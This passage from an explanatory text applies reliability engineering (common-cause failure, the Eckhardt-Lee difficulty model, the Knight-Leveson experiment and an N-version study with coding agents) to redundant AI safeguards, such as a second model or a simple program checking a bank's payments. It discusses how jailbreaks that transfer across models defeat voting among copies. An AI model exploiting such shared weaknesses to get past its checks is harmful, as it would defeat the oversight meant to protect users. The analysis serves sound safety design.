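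At higher temperatures, the second copy draws its own answer, so it may succeed where the first one failed. If the chance of failure on request x is ω, both copies fail with probability ω². In the running example, a second copy of the good model repeats the first copy's failure only 0.66% of the time. The check is weakest for the bad model, where the developer needs it most, because a second copy repeats the failure 68% of the time. Averaged over the models the developer might have, both copies fail on about 6.8 in 10,000 requests, which is 62% of the rate for one copy.

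A failure of several components from one shared cause is a *common-cause failure*. Unlike the state-of-knowledge correlation, it doesn't go away when the analyst learns θ. Suppose the developer knows that it has the good model. Two copies given different requests both fail once in 100 million times, which is θ². Given the same request, they both fail 66 times as often, because a request that is risky for one copy is risky for the other.

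Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to include both effects, since accounting for one does not account for the other. The two effects also apply to different groups of components. All the pumps in one cooling system might belong to a common-cause group, while every pump of that type in the plant shares one uncertain failure rate. For AI, the common-cause group would be the copies that handle the same request, while the group sharing an uncertain failure rate would be every copy of the AI model in the risk model.

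Conventional software has the same weakness. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, that identical copies of a program all fail together when an input triggers a design fault. But small differences between the inputs can help. Some fault-tolerant computers run two copies of the same software slightly out of step, and in one set of records this arrangement tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures needed an unusual internal state that didn't occur on both machines.

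The review also describes an experiment in which Ammann and Knight gave a program a slightly altered input after it had failed. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time. A developer could try something similar by rewording the request for the second copy, or by showing it the proposed payment without the customer's message. The wide range of results suggests measuring the benefit of such changes separately for each kind of failure.

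### Separately trained models and hard inputs

A second model trained from scratch has different weights, but some inputs may be hard for nearly every model the recipe could produce. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for programs written by separate teams, and the same mathematics applies directly to training runs.

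Let d(x) be the *difficulty* of input x, meaning the probability that a model from a random training run fails on it. (The right-hand column of the earlier table of good and bad models gives these difficulties.) On one particular input, two separately trained models fail independently, so both fail with probability d(x)². Averaging over the inputs that might arrive gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[d(X)^2] = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d(X))$$

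The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the two models fail together more often than m², even though the developer trained them independently. A failure of the first model is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the second model fails too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are always tossed under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

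The formula has the same form as the one for two copies on different inputs, except that the extra term is the variance of difficulty between inputs instead of the variance of θ between training runs. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) describes this as a duality between the choice of input and the choice of program.

Suppose that on 1% of inputs a random training run fails 10% of the time, and on the rest it fails 0.01% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. Two separately trained models both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 1 in 10,000. This is about 83 times the rate if their failures were independent, but still about 11 times lower than the failure rate of one model.

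In the running example, one model alone fails about once in 900 requests. Both instances fail with these chances under the four combinations of weights and inputs.

| | Different requests | Same request |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Two separately trained models | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 24,000 |

Adding more models reduces failures less than it would if the models failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered majority votes among programs that fail once in 5,000 uses on average, assuming a plausible spread in the difficulty of inputs. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes 17 with the assumed spread. If more than half of all programs would fail on some input, adding programs to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win on that input. A jailbreak that works on most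 models trained with the same recipe would be such an input.

### Different recipes

Littlewood and Miller extended the result to programs written by different methods, which correspond here to different training recipes. If recipes A and B have difficulties d_A and d_B, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = m_A\,m_B + \mathrm{Cov}\big(d_A(X),\, d_B(X)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both recipes, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Two models from different recipes could therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which is impossible for two models from the same recipe.

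Suppose both recipes match the earlier example, each with its own 1% of hard inputs. If the hard inputs are the same, both models fail together on 1 in 10,000 inputs. If half of them are the same, that rate falls to about 1 in 20,000, so the second recipe only halves the risk. If none are the same, it falls to about 1 in 4.8 million, nearly six times lower than if the models failed independently.

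Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and they note that a different method can be worse overall. In the example, a second recipe that failed on 20% of both hard and easy inputs would have no covariance with the first. But a pair made from one run of each recipe would fail about 2.2 times in 10,000, more than twice as often as two runs of the better recipe.

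### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The standard test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They gave the students one specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

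Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs from both universities shared failures, and roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers.

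Based on the published counts, two programs picked at random from the 27 would both fail on about 13 of the million tests. If their failures were independent, that number would be about 0.4, while a single program failed on about 700. As in the worked example, joint failures would be much more common than under independence (about 36 times) but much less common than failures of one program (about 54 times).

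These are averages, and a particular system can be much worse. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes of three programs were about ten times more reliable than single programs on average, but that some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The experiment covered only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundant programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that redundancy is useless.

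In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On the million main tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points where the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

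Using a different agent system gave little protection against shared mistakes. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed exactly the same tests in 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%) and 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%).

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for votes of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no trio failed more than 419 times. Voting thus protected against one unusually bad program but not against a mistake that many programs shared.

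Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once and did not compare training runs, so their results are more relevant to the choice of recipe than to the choice of seed. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), classical experiments relied on separate human teams for independence. With language models, the available substitutes are different models, programming languages and prompts.

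### Pairing a model with a simple channel

All these calculations need the covariance between two components that both fail sometimes, and that is hard to measure. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by pairing a complex channel with one so simple that it might never fail at all, like the two shutdown systems at Sizewell B. If the complex channel fails on a random demand with probability p_A, and the simple channel is imperfect with probability p_B, then

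$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The probability that the complex channel fails can then be multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, because imperfection is a property of the whole program and not of a particular demand. A failure of the complex channel may be evidence that the demand was hard, but a perfect program handles hard demands too.

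The bound applies only if the simple channel can prevent the harm by itself and assessors have strong evidence that it is perfect, such as a formal proof together with tests that found no failures. Their doubts about the two channels must also be unrelated. They would be related if, for example, both channels might rest on the same misunderstanding of what the system should do.

Littlewood and Rushby cover that possibility with an extra term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. With C at 1 in 100,000, p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels cannot bring the bound below C.

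They give an example of such a shared fault from a 2005 Airbus flight, when two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate monitor detected the low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. A single fault, in how the designers had defined a healthy computer, disabled both the control and the warning.

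For the bank, the simple channel could be a short program that blocks any payment above a fixed limit unless the customer confirms it by phone. If the program has a 1% chance of having a flaw, the model and the program together let a large fraudulent payment through at most about once in 90,000 attempts, before adding C. With a separately trained second model instead of the program, the rate in the running example is about once in 24,000. A language model could not serve as the simple channel, because even the good model fails once in 10,000 uses and so is certainly imperfect.

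That bound is for a single attempt. The program is either flawed or not, so there is a 99% chance that it always works and a 1% chance that, in the worst case, it never helps. The approach also works only for harms that a simple rule can define, such as "a payment above the limit without confirmation", and not for harms like "dangerous medical advice". Because either channel can block a payment, adding the second one increases false alarms.

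### What each kind of diversity buys

A developer can make the second instance differ from the first in several ways, and each protects against different causes of failure.

| What differs | What it protects against | What can still make both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sampled answer | Bad luck in sampling | Requests on which this model usually fails |
| The post-training run | A bad post-training draw | Weaknesses from the shared pretraining run |
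| The pretraining run as well | A bad draw at either stage | Requests that are hard for most runs of the recipe |
| The recipe as well | Requests that are hard for only one recipe | Requests that are hard for both recipes |
| The kind of safeguard: a model and a simple program | Requests that are hard for any model | A wrong rule, or a fault in something both channels rely on |

Drawing a new sample takes the least compute, but it doesn't help with requests that the model always fails. A new post-training run helps moderately if the concern is that the model is bad in general. Suppose pretraining accounted for five-eighths of the variance between runs in the running example, roughly its share in Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment. Two models that share a pretraining run would then both fail on different requests about 1.3 times in 100,000, compared with 2.0 times for two copies of one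 model and 0.12 times for two models from fully separate runs.

For a given request, a second model from a new post-training run gives some protection against repeating a failure. A model from a new pretraining run gives more, and changing the recipe as well adds little. In the refusal experiment, 75% of one model's reliable failures carried over to a model that shared its pretraining run, 61% to a model from another run of the same recipe, and 59% to a model from a different recipe. The recipes differed only in their pretraining text, so a model with a different architecture and different safety training might share fewer weaknesses.

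These percentages matter most when an attacker has already found a prompt that works on the first model. A second, separately trained model would then fail to stop the attack more than half the time, even if it rarely fails in ordinary use. The bank's payment limit would still hold, because the program that enforces it never reads the attacker's message.
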